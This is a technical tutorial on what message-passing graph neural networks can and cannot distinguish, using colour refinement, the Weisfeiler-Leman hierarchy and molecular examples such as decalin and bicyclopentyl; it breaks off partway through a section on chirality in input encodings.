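# Testing whether graph neural networks can tell similar structures apart

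## Graphs, message passing and what it means to tell two objects apart

A graph neural network is a machine-learning model whose input is a graph, which is a set of nodes and the edges that join some pairs of them. Chemists use such models to predict the properties of a molecule from its atoms and bonds, and other researchers apply them to proteins, social networks and recommendation systems. Most of these models work by message passing, in which the model repeatedly updates a list of numbers for each node using the lists of its neighbours. The method takes little computation and is often accurate, but some pairs of different graphs produce the same output in every network of this kind, whatever weights it learned in training. Researchers can test whether this limit matters for a particular model and set of molecules.

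### Graphs and their numberings

A graph is a triple $G = (V, E, X)$, where $V$ is the set of nodes, $E$ the set of edges and $X$ the node features, with one vector $x_v$ for each node $v$. In a molecular graph, the node features usually record the chemical element, and the edges may also have features, such as bond type. The neighbours of $v$, written $N(v)$, are the nodes that share an edge with $v$.

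A computer has to store the nodes of a graph in some order, but they have no natural order as the pixels of an image do, according to *Improving Graph Neural Network Expressivity via Subgraph Isomorphism Counting* (Bouritsas, Frasca and colleagues, 2020). Ten carbon atoms can be numbered in 3,628,800 ways, so a model that depended on the numbering could return millions of different boiling points for one substance. One remedy is to train the model on many renumbered copies and hope that it learns to ignore the order. The Coulomb matrix, an earlier representation of molecules, needed this treatment, according to *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry* (Gilmer, Schoenholz and colleagues, 2017). Graph neural networks don't need it, because each of their steps gives the same result in any order.

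Two graphs $G$ and $H$ are isomorphic if relabelling the nodes of one produces the other. Formally, this requires a one-to-one map $\pi$ from the nodes of $G$ onto those of $H$ such that $u$ and $v$ share an edge in $G$ if and only if $\pi(u)$ and $\pi(v)$ share one in $H$, and matched nodes have equal features. Isomorphic graphs represent the same object, so a model must treat them alike.

Ideally the converse would hold too, and graphs that are not isomorphic would always get different outputs. A network with that property would solve the graph isomorphism problem, for which no general polynomial-time algorithm is known. *Deterministic $n^{O(\log n)}$ Graph Isomorphism Algorithm via Inherited Decompositions* (Hajiaghayi and JafariRaviz, 2026) gives the best proven bound for graphs with $n$ nodes, $n^{O(\log n)}$, improving on an earlier bound of $\exp(O((\log n)^3))$. The lack of a known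 polynomial-time algorithm helps explain why designers settle for less than perfect separation, though it does not prove that every fast network must fail on some pair.

### The message-passing update

Gilmer and colleagues showed that at least eight published models were versions of one scheme. In each round, every node $v$ carries out two steps:

$$m_v^{(t+1)} = \sum_{w \in N(v)} M_t\big(h_v^{(t)},\, h_w^{(t)},\, e_{vw}\big), \qquad h_v^{(t+1)} = U_t\big(h_v^{(t)},\, m_v^{(t+1)}\big).$$

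Here $h_v^{(t)}$ is the vector of node $v$ after $t$ rounds, which starts as the node's features. The message function $M_t$ takes the node's own vector, one neighbour's vector and the features $e_{vw}$ of the edge between them. The node adds up the messages from all its neighbours, and the update function $U_t$ combines the total with the node's current vector. $M_t$ and $U_t$ contain the weights that training adjusts, and the same two functions apply to every node in the graph.

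After $T$ rounds, a readout function $R$ turns the node vectors into one prediction for the whole graph:

$$\hat{y} = R\big(\{\!\!\{\, h_v^{(T)} : v \in V \,\}\!\!\}\big).$$

The double braces denote a multiset, an unordered collection in which repeats count. *A Survey on The Expressive Power of Graph Neural Networks* (Sato, 2020) gives the example of $\{\!\!\{3,3,4\}\!\!\}$ and $\{\!\!\{3,4\}\!\!\}$, which are different multisets but would be equal as ordinary sets. $R$ must ignore order, and it can be as simple as a sum or a mean.

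Other networks replace the sum over neighbours with a mean, a maximum or a weighted average. *How Powerful Are Graph Neural Networks?* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2018) covers these variants with a general form in which the first step aggregates the multiset of neighbours' vectors and the second combines the result with the node's own vector. In all of these networks, information travels one edge per round, so after $k$ rounds a node's vector depends only on what lies within $k$ edges of it.

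The messages are also anonymous, so a node receives a collection of vectors with no indication of which node sent each one. If two nodes hold equal vectors and receive equal collections, their vectors will still be equal after the round, whatever the weights.

### Colour refinement by hand

Replacing the vectors with plain labels turns message passing into colour refinement, a test for isomorphism that Weisfeiler and Leman published in 1968 and that much of the literature calls 1-WL. All nodes begin with the same colour, or with colours that stand for their features. Each round then assigns new colours by the rule

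$$c_v^{(t+1)} = \mathrm{HASH}\big(c_v^{(t)},\, \{\!\!\{\, c_w^{(t)} : w \in N(v) \,\}\!\!\}\big),$$

where HASH gives every distinct combination a colour of its own. The procedure stops when a round splits no class of nodes any further. To compare two graphs, one runs it on both with the same HASH and counts the nodes of each colour. If the counts differ, the graphs are certainly not isomorphic. If they agree, the graphs may still be different, as *Breaking the Limits of Message Passing Graph Neural Networks* (2021) stresses in its account of the test. The procedure matters here because, by a theorem of Xu and colleagues, no message-passing network separates two graphs that colour refinement leaves together.

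In the smallest useful example, each graph has six nodes. One graph is two separate triangles, the other is a single hexagon, and all nodes have identical features. *A Short Tutorial on the Weisfeiler-Lehman Test and Its Variants* (Huang and Villar, 2022) uses the same pair. Every node starts out, say, grey and has exactly two neighbours. In the first round, HASH therefore receives the same combination for all twelve nodes, a grey node with two grey neighbours, and gives them all the same new colour. No class has split, so the procedure stops with six nodes of one colour in each graph.

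The same thing happens when nodes carry numbers instead of colours. Suppose that every node starts with the value 1 and that each update adds the neighbours' values to the node's own. In both the pair of triangles and the hexagon, every node has the value 3 after one round and 9 after two, so a readout that sums the values returns 54 for both graphs. Different weights would change the result, but it would always be the same for both graphs. A network of this type therefore cannot determine how many separate pieces a graph has, or whether it contains a triangle, unless the node features already provide that information.

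The argument extends to any two regular graphs (graphs in which every node has the same number of neighbours) with the same size, number of neighbours and features. Sato gives the example of two real molecules, decaprismane and dodecahedrane. Both have the formula C<sub>20</sub>H<sub>20</sub>, and in both each carbon bonds to three other carbons.

### Decalin and bicyclopentyl

The graphs need not be regular, however. Both Sato and Bouritsas et al. illustrate this with decalin and bicyclopentyl, two hydrocarbons with the formula C<sub>10</sub>H<sub>18</sub>. Decalin has two six-membered carbon rings that share a bond, while bicyclopentyl has two five-membered carbon rings joined by a bond. Without the hydrogens, each skeleton has ten carbons and eleven bonds.

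Colour refinement starts by giving all ten carbons in each skeleton the same colour. The first round separates them by number of neighbours: two branching carbons have three, and the other eight have two. The second round splits those eight into four that are next to a branching carbon and four that have only two-neighbour carbons beside them. The third round gives both molecules the pattern in the table below, and no colour splits again.

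| Class of carbon | Number in each skeleton | Neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Branching | 2 | one branching, two next-to-branching |
| Next to branching | 4 | one branching, one further out |
| Further out | 4 | one next-to-branching, one further out |

The counts are two, four and four in both molecules, so neither colour refinement nor a message-passing network can distinguish them. Putting the hydrogens back does not help, because in both molecules each branching carbon carries one hydrogen and every other carbon carries two.

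Within each molecule, the colouring is as good as it can be, because carbons in the same class are related by a symmetry of the skeleton and a model should treat them alike. *Recipe for a General, Powerful, Scalable Graph Transformer* (2022) also uses decalin to show that symmetric atoms receive the same colour. The error appears only when one compares the two molecules.

Message passing cannot tell bicyclopentyl from decalin because the messages don't identify the atoms they come from. In bicyclopentyl, a walk around the ring from a branching carbon returns to the same atom after five steps. In decalin, the corresponding five steps lead to the other branching carbon. The two branching carbons have the same colour, so the same message arrives in either case, and it doesn't show whether the walk has returned to its start or reached the other carbon.

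Several simple quantities do differ between the two molecules. Bouritsas and colleagues separate the pair by counting cycles. *Molecular Topological Profile (MOLTOP)* (2024) relies on the bond between the two rings of bicyclopentyl, which is a bridge, meaning that removing it would cut the skeleton in two. Decalin has no such bond. The number of five-step closed walks, which begin and end at the same atom, also differs. Bicyclopentyl has twenty, ten for each ring, and decalin has none. All of this can be computed from the list of bonds that the network receives.

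### Four reasons for identical outputs

Decalin and bicyclopentyl form a collision, a pair of different objects that a model represents identically. Deciding whether message passing causes a collision requires a definition of "can distinguish". Papp and Wattenhofer (2022), in *A Theoretical Comparison of Graph Neural Network Extensions*, say an architecture can distinguish two inputs if at least one realisation of it gives them different outputs. This is the architecture's expressiveness, which *Unifying Graph Neural Networks Through a Common Layer Equation* (2026) describes as what a network can separate "independently of optimization". Realised expressiveness is what one implemented model separates when it is run, which may be much less. Identical outputs can have at least four causes, each of which calls for a different response.

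A model may fail to tell two objects apart because its input omits the difference. Decalin, for example, has two forms: cis, with the hydrogens on the branching carbons on the same side, and trans, with them on opposite sides. A plain list of atoms and bonds is the same for both forms, so no model can tell them apart unless its input includes more than this list.

It is sometimes unclear whether the input lacks the information a network needs. Gilmer and colleagues tested networks on QM9, a set of about 134,000 small organic molecules with 13 calculated properties each. The networks reached the accuracy chemists look for on 11 of the properties when the input included atom positions, and on 5 when it was the bond graph alone. But QM9 gives a single low-energy shape for each molecule, and a network might partly work out that shape from the bonds. Some of the shortfall may therefore come from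 failing to learn information that the bond graph indirectly contains.

A message-passing network cannot tell decalin from bicyclopentyl, whatever its weights, even though the input contains the difference. This is a limit of the architecture, so more data and longer training don't help. Telling the two apart requires changing the architecture or supplying a precomputed feature, such as the number of rings of each size.

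Training may also have failed to find weights that would work. Hexane is a chain of six carbons and cyclohexane a ring of six. Colour refinement separates the two skeletons in one round, because the ends of the chain have only one neighbour. Yet a network whose weights on the neighbours' messages happen to be zero would return one answer for both. Ayday, Sabanayagam and Ghoshdastidar (2026), in *Different Statistical Perspectives for Understanding Generalisation in Graph Neural Networks*, review a bound that helps to keep this cause apart from the limits of the architecture. With probability at least $1-\delta$, a network $\hat f$ that minimises the error on $m$ training graphs satisfies

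$$\mathcal{R}(\hat f) \;\le\; \inf_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \mathcal{R}(f) \;+\; O\Big(\widehat{\mathfrak{R}}_m(\mathcal{F}) + \sqrt{\tfrac{\log(1/\delta)}{m}}\Big).$$

$\mathcal{R}$ is the expected error on new graphs and $\mathcal{F}$ is the set of all functions that the architecture can compute. The first term on the right is the error of the best possible weights, including error due to information that the input omits or the architecture cannot use. The second term accounts for the error added by learning from a finite sample. It contains the Rademacher complexity $\widehat{\mathfrak{R}}_m(\mathcal{F})$, which measures how well the architecture could fit random labels. The bound assumes that training reaches the minimum, so a poor optimiser can add further error.

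Finally, a network may not need to separate the two objects to fit the data. Decalin and bicyclopentyl have the same formula and hence the same molecular mass, so a model that predicts mass should give them the same answer. Sato notes that a message-passing network must misclassify one of the two molecules only if their labels differ. A network trained on a task like this may also ignore differences that its architecture could have used, because separating them would not have reduced its training error. This only becomes a problem when someone applies the same network to a property that depends on those differences.

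### Expressiveness and generalisation

When two objects have different labels, a model must be able to separate them to get both right, so expressiveness is in this sense necessary. It is not sufficient for good predictions on new data, as Zopf (2022) emphasises in *1-WL Expressiveness Is (Almost) All You Need*. A lookup table that stores a unique code and the correct label for every training graph separates all of them, but it provides no useful prediction for a graph it does not contain.

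More expressiveness may even be a disadvantage. In *Rademacher Meets Colors*, Carrasco, Deberaldini Netto and colleagues (2025) prove an upper bound on a network's Rademacher complexity that grows with the number of classes into which a colouring divides the inputs. A finer colouring raises this bound and so weakens the guarantee. Since the guarantee is only an upper limit on error, this does not show that a more expressive network will do worse in any given case.

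Xu and colleagues also point out that separating structures does not capture how similar they are. Colour refinement gives two neighbourhoods either the same colour or different colours, so it treats a pair that differs by a single distant atom the same way as a pair with nothing in common. A trained network can give similar structures similar representations, so what it learns about one molecule can inform its prediction for another.

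## Working out what a given network cannot distinguish

Colour refinement can identify structures that a network cannot tell apart, without any need to train the network. Xu and colleagues and, independently, Morris, Ritzert and colleagues (2018), in *Weisfeiler and Leman Go Neural*, proved that message passing can separate only structures that colour refinement separates, and that a network with suitable functions and enough layers can separate all of them. The proofs are short and show which parts of a model determine what it can distinguish.

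### Equal colours force equal vectors

Run colour refinement on two graphs $G$ and $H$ with the same HASH, and run any message-passing network on both. The claim is that for any two nodes $u$ and $v$, in the same graph or in different ones, and for every round $t$,

$$c_u^{(t)} = c_v^{(t)} \;\Longrightarrow\; h_u^{(t)} = h_v^{(t)}.$$

The proof is by induction on $t$. At the start the colours stand for the node features, so nodes of equal colour have equal vectors. Suppose the claim holds after round $t$, and let $u$ and $v$ have the same colour after round $t+1$. HASH never gives one colour to two different combinations, so $u$ and $v$ had the same colour after round $t$, and their neighbours had the same multiset of colours. We can therefore pair each neighbour of $u$ with a neighbour of $v$ of the same colour. By assumption, paired neighbours have equal vectors, as do $u$ and $v$. The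 network's functions therefore receive the same input at $u$ as at $v$ and return the same result.

If graphs $G$ and $H$ have the same number of nodes of each colour after the last round, their nodes can be paired so that both nodes in each pair have the same vector. The readout then receives the same multiset of vectors for both graphs and gives the same output.

The argument holds for any message and update functions, however large they are and whatever their weights. It also covers attention networks, which weight each neighbour's message, because they compute the weights from the same vectors. If edges have features, colour refinement must use them too, by hashing each neighbour's colour together with the feature of the connecting edge.

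The proof concerns single nodes, so it also limits predictions about them. Morris and colleagues give the example of a graph made up of a triangle and a separate square. Each of the seven nodes has two neighbours, and all of them keep the same colour, so no message-passing network can pick out the three in the triangle.

### When a network matches colour refinement

A network can do worse than colour refinement, because its functions may return the same vector for different inputs. A function that never does this is injective. Xu and colleagues showed that a network with injective updates and an injective readout separates every pair of graphs that colour refinement separates, provided it has enough layers. The proof is again by induction. If different colours correspond to different vectors after round $t$, then different combinations of colours correspond to different combinations of vectors.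 The injective update maps these combinations to different vectors, so different colours still correspond to different vectors after round $t+1$.

A sum can be injective if the network first transforms the vectors. Xu and colleagues number the possible features $1, 2, 3, \ldots$ and replace feature number $Z$ with $N^{-Z}$, where $N$ is larger than the size of any neighbourhood. With $N = 10$, carbon becomes 0.1, nitrogen 0.01 and oxygen 0.001. Two carbons and an oxygen add up to 0.201, and the digits give the count of each element.

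The transformation is necessary because a network that added atomic numbers directly could not distinguish a carbon and an oxygen (6 + 8) from two nitrogens (7 + 7). Xu and colleagues proved that a single layer of weights followed by a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, does not always remove such coincidences if the layer has no bias term. Giving each element its own position in the vector avoids the problem in the first round. For later rounds, Xu and colleagues use a small network with more than one layer, called a multilayer perceptron (MLP).

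The update must also keep a node's own vector apart from those of its neighbours. In the digit code, a carbon with one oxygen neighbour and an oxygen with one carbon neighbour both give 0.101 if the network simply adds everything up. The Graph Isomorphism Network (GIN), which Xu and colleagues designed to meet the conditions of their theorem, therefore gives the node's own vector a different weight:

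$$h_v^{(t+1)} = \mathrm{MLP}\Big((1+\epsilon)\, h_v^{(t)} + \sum_{w \in N(v)} h_w^{(t)}\Big).$$

Any irrational $\epsilon$ works in the proof. In practice it can be learned, or set to zero at a slight loss of expressiveness.

Means and maxima lose information that the sum keeps. In the table, carbon is (1, 0) and oxygen is (0, 1).

| Neighbours | Sum | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| C, C | (2, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
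| C, C, C | (3, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| C, O | (1, 1) | (1/2, 1/2) | (1, 1) |
| C, O, O | (1, 2) | (1/3, 2/3) | (1, 1) |
| C, C, O, O | (2, 2) | (1/2, 1/2) | (1, 1) |

The sum differs in every row. The mean keeps only the proportions of each kind of neighbour, and the maximum keeps only which kinds are present. Transforming the vectors beforehand cannot recover what the mean and maximum lose.

If all nodes start with the same features, taking the mean or maximum over neighbours gives every node the same vector after every round, so the vectors carry no information about the structure. A network that also takes a mean over the nodes at the end could not tell hexane's carbon chain from cyclohexane's ring. When Xu and colleagues classified Reddit discussion threads with identical starting features, the networks that used means did no better than guessing. The mean loses less information when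 features are varied and seldom repeat within a neighbourhood. Including each node's number of neighbours as a feature also helps, because the mean and the count together determine the sum.

### What the matching result assumes

The upper bound holds for every network, but the proof that a network can reach it needs conditions that real networks meet only in part. Xu and colleagues assume that the possible features can be listed, as chemical elements can, and that neighbourhoods have a maximum size. Partial charges and distances are real numbers, and for these *Geometric Deep Learning* (2021) reports that an injective update needs as many aggregators as the node has neighbours, not just one. Sato adds that an MLP approximating an injective function may not be injective itself if there are infinitely many possible features.

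Numerical precision also limits what a network can distinguish. If no atom has more than four neighbours, the digit code can use $N = 5$. An ordinary 32-bit floating-point number has 24 binary digits of precision, enough to store the counts of about ten kinds of neighbour. The number of kinds usually grows over the rounds as colours split, so a network needs either higher precision or more numbers per node. Morris and colleagues use more numbers per node. For any given graph with $n$ nodes, they construct weights that match colour refinement with at most $2n$ numbers per node. Their construction uses a step function, which two ReLU layers can replace, but this doubles the depth.

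Depth matters because colour refinement can take up to about $n$ rounds to finish on a graph with $n$ nodes, while a network has a fixed number of layers. For any pair of graphs, some network is deep enough. But Kostylev points out in *Foundations of Graph Neural Networks (A Logician's View)* that no single network reproduces the final colouring on graphs of every size. Kostylev therefore distinguishes separating power, which allows a different network for each pair, from uniform expressive power, which requires one network to compute a function correctly on all graphs.

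Even when suitable weights exist, training may not find them. *Which Algorithms Can Graph Neural Networks Learn?* (Wittig, Vasileiou and colleagues, 2026) gives conditions under which a small enough loss on a finite training set guarantees a small error on every graph, including graphs much larger than those in training. Roughly, the training set must contain something close to every possible input, and the outputs of both the network and the target function must change only gradually between similar inputs. The training loss includes a penalty on networks whose outputs change too fast.

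The guarantee covers networks that aggregate by means, maxima or suitably normalised sums. It does not cover the plain sum, which gives GIN its separating power, on graphs whose nodes can have any number of neighbours. For example, one layer with a sum can count a node's neighbours exactly, but this count has no upper limit in complete graphs of growing size, where every node is joined to every other, so no finite training set can include values close to every possible count. Such a network may still learn to count neighbours, but the guarantee does not apply to it. This particular obstacle does not arise for molecules, because each atom has few bonds.

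Wittig and colleagues also do not prove that gradient descent, the usual training method, reaches a small enough loss. It did in their experiments on shortest paths of two or three steps, and the errors did not grow on test graphs of up to 1,024 nodes. In these experiments, they marked the node where the paths start. Without the mark, colour refinement cannot identify that node, and the test error on random graphs with 64 nodes rose from about 0.003 to 0.97.

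### Trees, random graphs and rings

Colour refinement separates any two non-isomorphic trees (connected graphs without cycles). If two trees have the same final colour counts, we can match a node $v$ in one to a node $v'$ of the same colour in the other. Their neighbours have the same multiset of colours, so we can match these by colour too. We repeat this outwards from each matched pair, leaving out the neighbours already matched. Because trees have no cycles, this process never returns to a visited node, so it ends with a complete matching of the two trees, which is an isomorphism.

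This means that a message-passing network with enough layers can separate the carbon skeletons of all alkanes without rings. It may fail to separate two graphs with cycles, because two routes that meet at one node in the first graph can lead to two different nodes in the second. For example, it cannot distinguish decalin from bicyclopentyl.

Colour refinement also succeeds on almost all random graphs. Huang and Villar write that it distinguishes "most pairs of graphs", citing a 1979 result by Babai and Kučera. If a coin toss decides whether an edge joins each pair of nodes, the probability that every node ends up with its own colour approaches one as the number of nodes grows. The colours then show directly how to match two isomorphic graphs. We can infer little about molecules from this, because their atoms have few neighbours and come from a few elements, so repeated colours are common.

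The failures all involve cycles, and regular graphs are the extreme case. Besides missing triangles, a message-passing network cannot in general tell whether a node lies on a cycle of length five, as Kostylev points out. It can still give the right answer on a dataset where another feature happens to reveal the rings. For example, if all five-membered rings contain an oxygen and no other rings do, the network can use the oxygen instead.

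### Counting tree patterns

There is an exact description of what colour refinement detects. A homomorphism from a small pattern $F$ to a graph $G$ assigns to each node of $F$ a node of $G$ so that edges go to edges. It may send two nodes of the pattern to the same node of the graph. Write $\mathrm{hom}(F, G)$ for the number of such maps. Dell, Grohe and Rattan (2018), in *Lovász Meets Weisfeiler and Leman*, proved that colour refinement fails to distinguish $G$ and $H$ if and only if

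$$\mathrm{hom}(T, G) = \mathrm{hom}(T, H) \quad \text{for every tree } T.$$

We can map a tree with $m$ edges into either the two triangles or the hexagon by placing its nodes one at a time, working outwards from a root. The root can go to any of six nodes, and each further node has two choices, so every such tree has $6 \cdot 2^m$ maps into either graph. A triangle, which is not a tree, has twelve maps into the pair of triangles and none into the hexagon.

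When nodes have features, the patterns must include them too. *Color Refinement, Homomorphisms, and Hypergraphs* (2019) states the theorem for trees with coloured nodes, where a map must preserve colours. Two molecules are then indistinguishable only if every labelled tree, such as a carbon attached to an oxygen and two nitrogens, has the same number of maps into each.

Two graphs can have the same number of maps from a pattern but contain different numbers of copies of it as a subgraph. A path with three edges is a tree, and there are 48 maps from it into each of the two graphs. But the hexagon contains six such paths as subgraphs, and the pair of triangles contains none, because a triangle has only three nodes. The map counts still match because a map can fold the path so that its two ends coincide, which turns it into a triangle. So a network that cannot detect rings may also be unable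 to count some paths. *On Weisfeiler-Leman Invariance* (2018) uses a general formula that computes the number of copies of a pattern as a subgraph from the numbers of maps from all its folded forms. Colour refinement is sure to determine the subgraph count if all these forms are trees, as they are for a node with any number of neighbours attached.

Dell and colleagues also connect colour refinement with linear equations. Let $A$ and $B$ be the adjacency matrices of $G$ and $H$, which have a 1 for each pair of nodes joined by an edge and a 0 elsewhere. An isomorphism is a matrix $X$ of zeros and ones, with a single 1 in each row and column, such that $AX = XB$. Colour refinement fails to separate the graphs exactly when this equation has a solution if $X$ may contain any non-negative fractions, as long as each row and column adds up to one. For the two triangles and the hexagon, the matrix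 with 1/6 in every position is such a solution.

### Describing the limit in logic

Another exact description uses logical formulas. Two graphs receive the same colour counts if and only if they satisfy the same sentences of two-variable counting logic. This logic can say "there are at least $n$ nodes such that", written $\exists^{\geq n}$, but it has only the variables $x$ and $y$, which a sentence may use again and again. With $E(x,y)$ for "an edge joins $x$ and $y$", one such sentence is

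$$\exists x\,\big(\exists^{\geq 3} y\, E(x,y) \;\wedge\; \exists^{\geq 2} y\,(E(x,y) \wedge \neg \exists^{\geq 2} x\, E(y,x))\big).$$

Colour refinement separates the carbon skeletons of 2-methylpentane and 3-methylpentane, because only the first has a carbon with three neighbours, two of which have no other neighbour. Counting each carbon's neighbours would not be enough to separate them, since in both skeletons one carbon has three neighbours, two have two and three have one.

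A logical sentence needs three variables to describe a triangle, because it must still refer to the first node when it introduces the third. With only two variables, it must reuse one for the third node and can no longer refer to the node that variable stood for. Message passing has the same limitation because messages don't identify the nodes that sent them.

For single nodes, the matching language is graded modal logic, whose formulas start at a node and can refer to other nodes only by moving from neighbour to neighbour. *Logical Expressiveness of Graph Neural Networks with Hierarchical Node Individualization* (Soeteman and ten Cate, 2025) gives the example $\Diamond^{\geq 2}\top \wedge \Box p$, which holds at a node that has at least two neighbours and whose neighbours all have the property $p$. If $p$ means "is a carbon", the formula describes an atom bonded to at least two others, all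 of them carbons.

The logic also helps to check whether a network can compute a particular property on graphs of every size. Kostylev reviews a theorem by Barceló and colleagues about node properties expressible in first-order logic. A message-passing network can compute such a property if and only if the property is also expressible in graded modal logic. Graded modal logic cannot express "this atom is in a five-membered ring" or "there is a chlorine somewhere else in this molecule", so a standard message-passing network cannot compute either property. Adding a step that collects information from all the nodes at once lets the network compute the second.

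### Colouring pairs and larger groups

The stronger versions of colour refinement colour ordered groups of $k$ nodes instead of single nodes. The procedure, known as $k$-WL, has these steps:

1. List all $n^k$ groups $(v_1, \ldots, v_k)$, including those in which a node appears more than once.
2. Give two groups the same starting colour if they look the same position by position, with the same features, the same edges and the same repetitions.
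3. For each group, replace one of its nodes by every node of the graph in turn and collect the colours of the resulting groups. Do this for each position.
4. Give the group a new colour based on its old colour and these collections.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until no class splits, then compare the number of groups of each colour in the two graphs.

Step 3 has two versions, which the literature numbers differently. The version that Morris et al. and Huang and Villar call $k$-WL collects the colours for each position separately. The "folklore" version puts a node $w$ in each position in turn and records the $k$ resulting colours together before moving on to the next node.

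The two versions already differ in which graphs they can separate at $k=2$, as Huang and Villar show with the two triangles and the hexagon. Each graph has 36 ordered pairs: six that repeat a node, twelve that are joined by an edge and eighteen that are not. In the version with separate collections, replacing either member of any pair with each node in turn always gives one repeated, two joined and three unjoined pairs, so no class splits and the graphs are not separated. The folklore version considers the pairs $(w,v)$ and $(u,w)$ together for each node $w$. When $u$ and $v$ are joined, there is one $w$ in a triangle for which both pairs are joined and none in the hexagon, so the graphs separate in the first round.

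In general, the folklore version with groups of $k$ nodes is as strong as the other version with groups of $k+1$. The table shows how the numbering matches the two descriptions above and uses treewidth, which measures how far a graph is from being a tree. Trees have treewidth 1, rings have 2, and a complete graph on $k+1$ nodes has $k$.

| Folklore numbering | Other numbering | Variables in counting logic | Patterns whose map counts decide |
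|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (colour refinement) | 1 and 2 | 2 | trees |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | treewidth at most 2 |
| $k$ | $k+1$ | $k+1$ | treewidth at most $k$ |

A claim that a model "matches 3-WL" is therefore ambiguous until the reader knows which numbering it uses. Dell and colleagues use the folklore numbering, as do Soeteman and ten Cate. The original algorithm can also cause confusion. According to *On Weisfeiler-Leman Invariance*, the procedure that Weisfeiler and Leman described in 1968 coloured pairs of nodes, so it is now called the two-dimensional version, and colour refinement is the simpler one-dimensional version.

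The 2-dimensional folklore Weisfeiler-Leman test can count rings of up to seven nodes as subgraphs, because every folded form of such a ring has treewidth at most 2. The guarantee stops at seven because a ring of eight nodes can fold onto the complete graph on four nodes, which has treewidth 3.

Networks can imitate these procedures by keeping a vector for each group of nodes. To save memory, Morris and colleagues use unordered sets of $k$ nodes instead of ordered groups. *Weisfeiler and Leman go sparse* (2019) notes that the set version is provably weaker than the ordered version it studies. Readers cannot tell from the name "$k$-GNN" alone which version a model follows.

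### Graphs that defeat every fixed k

Cai, Fürer and Immerman showed in 1992 that no fixed $k$ separates all graphs. They replace each node of a base graph with a cluster that has one new node for every way of selecting an even number of the old node's edges. If an edge $e$ joined two old nodes, a new node from one cluster is joined to a new node from the other when both selected $e$ or neither did. A second, "twisted" graph differs only at one edge of the base graph, where two new nodes are joined if exactly one of them selected that edge.

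If the base graph is a triangle, each of its nodes has two edges and is replaced by a cluster of two nodes, one that selects neither edge and one that selects both. Without the twist, edges join only nodes of the same kind, which gives two separate triangles. With the twist, a path changes kind once each time it goes round, so it must go round twice to close, which gives a hexagon. This pair of graphs, the standard example of two graphs that colour refinement cannot tell apart, is the smallest case of the construction.

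With the complete graph on four nodes as the base, each cluster has four nodes and the two resulting graphs, known as the 4×4 rook's graph and the Shrikhande graph, have sixteen each. Only the untwisted graph contains four nodes that are all joined to one another, such as the four that select no edges, one from each cluster. In the twisted graph, four such nodes would also have to come from different clusters. Each node selects an even number of edges, so the total number of selections would be even. But each ordinary edge of the base graph would be selected by both of its ends or by neither, and the twisted edge by exactly one, so the total would also have to be odd, which is impossible.

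The twist is hard to find because it has no fixed location. If an old node has edges $e$ and $f$, we can relabel its cluster by reversing whether each new node selects $e$ and whether it selects $f$. Every selection remains even, but a twist at $e$ moves to $f$. Repeating this moves the twist along any path in the base graph. A procedure that examines $k$ nodes at a time fixes at most $k$ clusters at once, and if the base graph is well enough connected, the twist can always move outside them. Folklore $k$-WL fails whenever the treewidth of the base graph exceeds $k$. It separates the triangle pair at $k=2$ but the sixteen-node pair only at $k=3$.

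Raising $k$ far enough still removes every collision among graphs of limited size, since groups as large as the graph describe it completely. But the computation grows quickly, because a molecule of 50 atoms has 2,500 ordered pairs and 125,000 ordered triples.

### Placing a model

To find the test that matches a particular model, one needs its code or a full description of its layers.

1. List the inputs. Every node feature that the network receives belongs in the starting colours, including ring counts or other quantities computed beforehand, and edge features belong in the HASH. Some inputs are hidden in the layers. Ayday and colleagues describe two common forms of graph convolution. One takes a plain mean over a node and its neighbours, and the other divides each message by the square roots of the numbers of neighbours (plus one) at both ends of the edge. In the second form, the number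 of neighbours counts as an input. If the network receives a unique identifier for each node, the bound no longer applies, and *Weisfeiler and Leman go Machine Learning* (2021) describes networks that gain expressiveness in this way. One must then check that renumbering the nodes leaves the output unchanged.
2. Find what each layer updates. If it updates single nodes from their neighbours, the test is colour refinement. For a mean, replace the multiset of neighbours' colours in the HASH with their proportions, and for a maximum, with the set of colours present. If the layer updates ordered pairs or larger groups, the test is $k$-WL in the version that matches the update rule. Networks that work on interatomic distances need a geometric test instead.
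3. Count the updates and stop the test after that many rounds. With identical starting features, a network with one update cannot separate the skeletons of 2-methylpentane and 3-methylpentane, while a network with two can. Papers count layers differently. Xu and colleagues include the input among their five layers and compare them with four rounds of colour refinement.
4. Examine the readout. A sum can preserve the number of nodes of each colour, but a mean preserves only the proportions, so it gives the same output for one hexagon as for two. A step that sends information from all nodes to every node after each round can tell an atom about a distant part of its molecule. It does not separate two graphs with the same colour counts, because both would receive the same information.
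5. Run the test on the two graphs. If it leaves them together, no choice of weights will separate them. If it separates them, whether a trained network does so depends on its width, its precision and the weights that training found.

The GIN with $\epsilon = 0$ that Xu and colleagues trained on molecules takes atom types as input, adds up the neighbours' vectors in each of four updates, and sums over the atoms at the end. The matching test is four rounds of colour refinement starting from the atom types. The network's update has no term for bond types, so if the hydrogens are left out, it receives benzene and cyclohexane as the same graph.

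## Checking what the input encoding leaves out

If the input leaves out bond types and hydrogens, benzene and cyclohexane are both encoded as the same ring of six carbon atoms. A model sees only the encoding, so if $\mathrm{enc}(A) = \mathrm{enc}(B)$, then $f(\mathrm{enc}(A)) = f(\mathrm{enc}(B))$ for every function $f$. This is true of networks that match $k$-WL at any $k$, and even of a lookup table. Running colour refinement on such a pair would only compare a graph with itself. The encoding is therefore the first thing to check, and doing so doesn't require a trained model.

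An encoding method can also fail in the opposite way, by giving the same object several encodings. A network may then predict different energies for the same crystal, depending on which file it is given.

### Mirror images and cis/trans forms

A carbon atom bonded to four different groups can hold them in two mirror-image arrangements, which chemists label R and S. The two resulting molecules are enantiomers. Double bonds and the fused rings of decalin can have cis and trans forms. A bond graph represents both enantiomers identically, and does the same for cis and trans forms, unless its features include stereochemical labels.

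Leaving out chirality does no harm for some properties. Adams, Pattanaik and Coley (2021) point out in *Learning 3D Representations of Molecular Chirality with Invariance to Bond Rotations* that enantiomers have the same melting point, boiling point and electronic energy. But enantiomers can behave very differently around other chiral molecules (molecules that differ from their mirror image), such as proteins. Xie, Wang and Qiu (2026) give an example in *GSF-χ*, the drug thalidomide, whose S form binds the protein cereblon about ten times more strongly than its R form.

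Some properties change sign on reflection, such as the direction in which a substance rotates polarised light. If the true values for two enantiomers are $y$ and $-y$ and a model predicts the same value $p$ for both, its mean squared error on the pair is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[(y-p)^2 + (-y-p)^2\big] = y^2 + p^2 \;\ge\; y^2.$$

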